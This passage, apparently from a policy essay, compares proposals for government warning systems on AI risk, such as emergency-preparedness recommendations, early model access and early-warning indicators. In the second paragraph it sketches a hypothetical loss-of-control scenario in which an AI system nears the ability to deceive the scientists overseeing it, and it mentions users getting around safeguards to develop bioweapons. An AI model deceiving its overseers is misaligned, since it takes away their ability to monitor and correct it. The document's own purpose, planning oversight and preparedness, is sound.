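Several proposals would have governments watch for dangerous AI, but mainly to warn officials. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes ten recommendations to the US government. They include a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers in an emergency, formal plans with "triggers" for activating them, and regular drills to find faults in the plans. None of the ten is a public alert level.

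They worked through three scenarios: losing control of an AI system, the theft of a powerful model, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, an AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold. Tests show that the system is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to tell, and the company presses on because it fears a less careful competitor.

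In that story the most important warning signs are inside one company, and a clock based on websites and news feeds would miss them. To find such signs, Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and government auditors who work inside the companies. The United States took a smaller step in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system of evaluation and early access for the most advanced models (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Early access may help officials notice a danger, but they would still have to decide when to warn others.

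An alert to officials avoids some of the color scale's problems. The government could name the model and the threat without alarming the public or tipping off an attacker, and a small unit could agree with each recipient in advance on what to do. Drills would matter most, because the national terrorism exercises showed that plans could fail in the same way two years in a row. But outsiders could not tell whether the system worked, and if an adviser ignored an alert, the public might never hear of it.

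Warnings could also pass between governments. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that each side will hold back only if confident that the other is constrained too, and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Defining a warning sign would matter more in such a pact than it did in HSPD-3, because two rivals would have to agree that one had appeared.

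The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 guide for policymakers, comes closest to what critics of the color scale had wanted. It analyzes threat, vulnerability and consequence separately. It recommends that the government track a small set of early-warning indicators, including how fast AI is spreading, how long a task it can complete unaided, how much it contributes to AI research, and whether it is gaining abilities with both civilian and military uses. Each indicator would be tied to a decision point, so that a change in the evidence would prompt a policy choice.

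The guide also suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether they expect it to arrive in time to act. Those are also good questions for the people who run a public gauge. But the guide gives no value for any indicator and does not specify what decision should follow. A government that adopted it would still have to write those rules, which the designers of the color scale also left to others.
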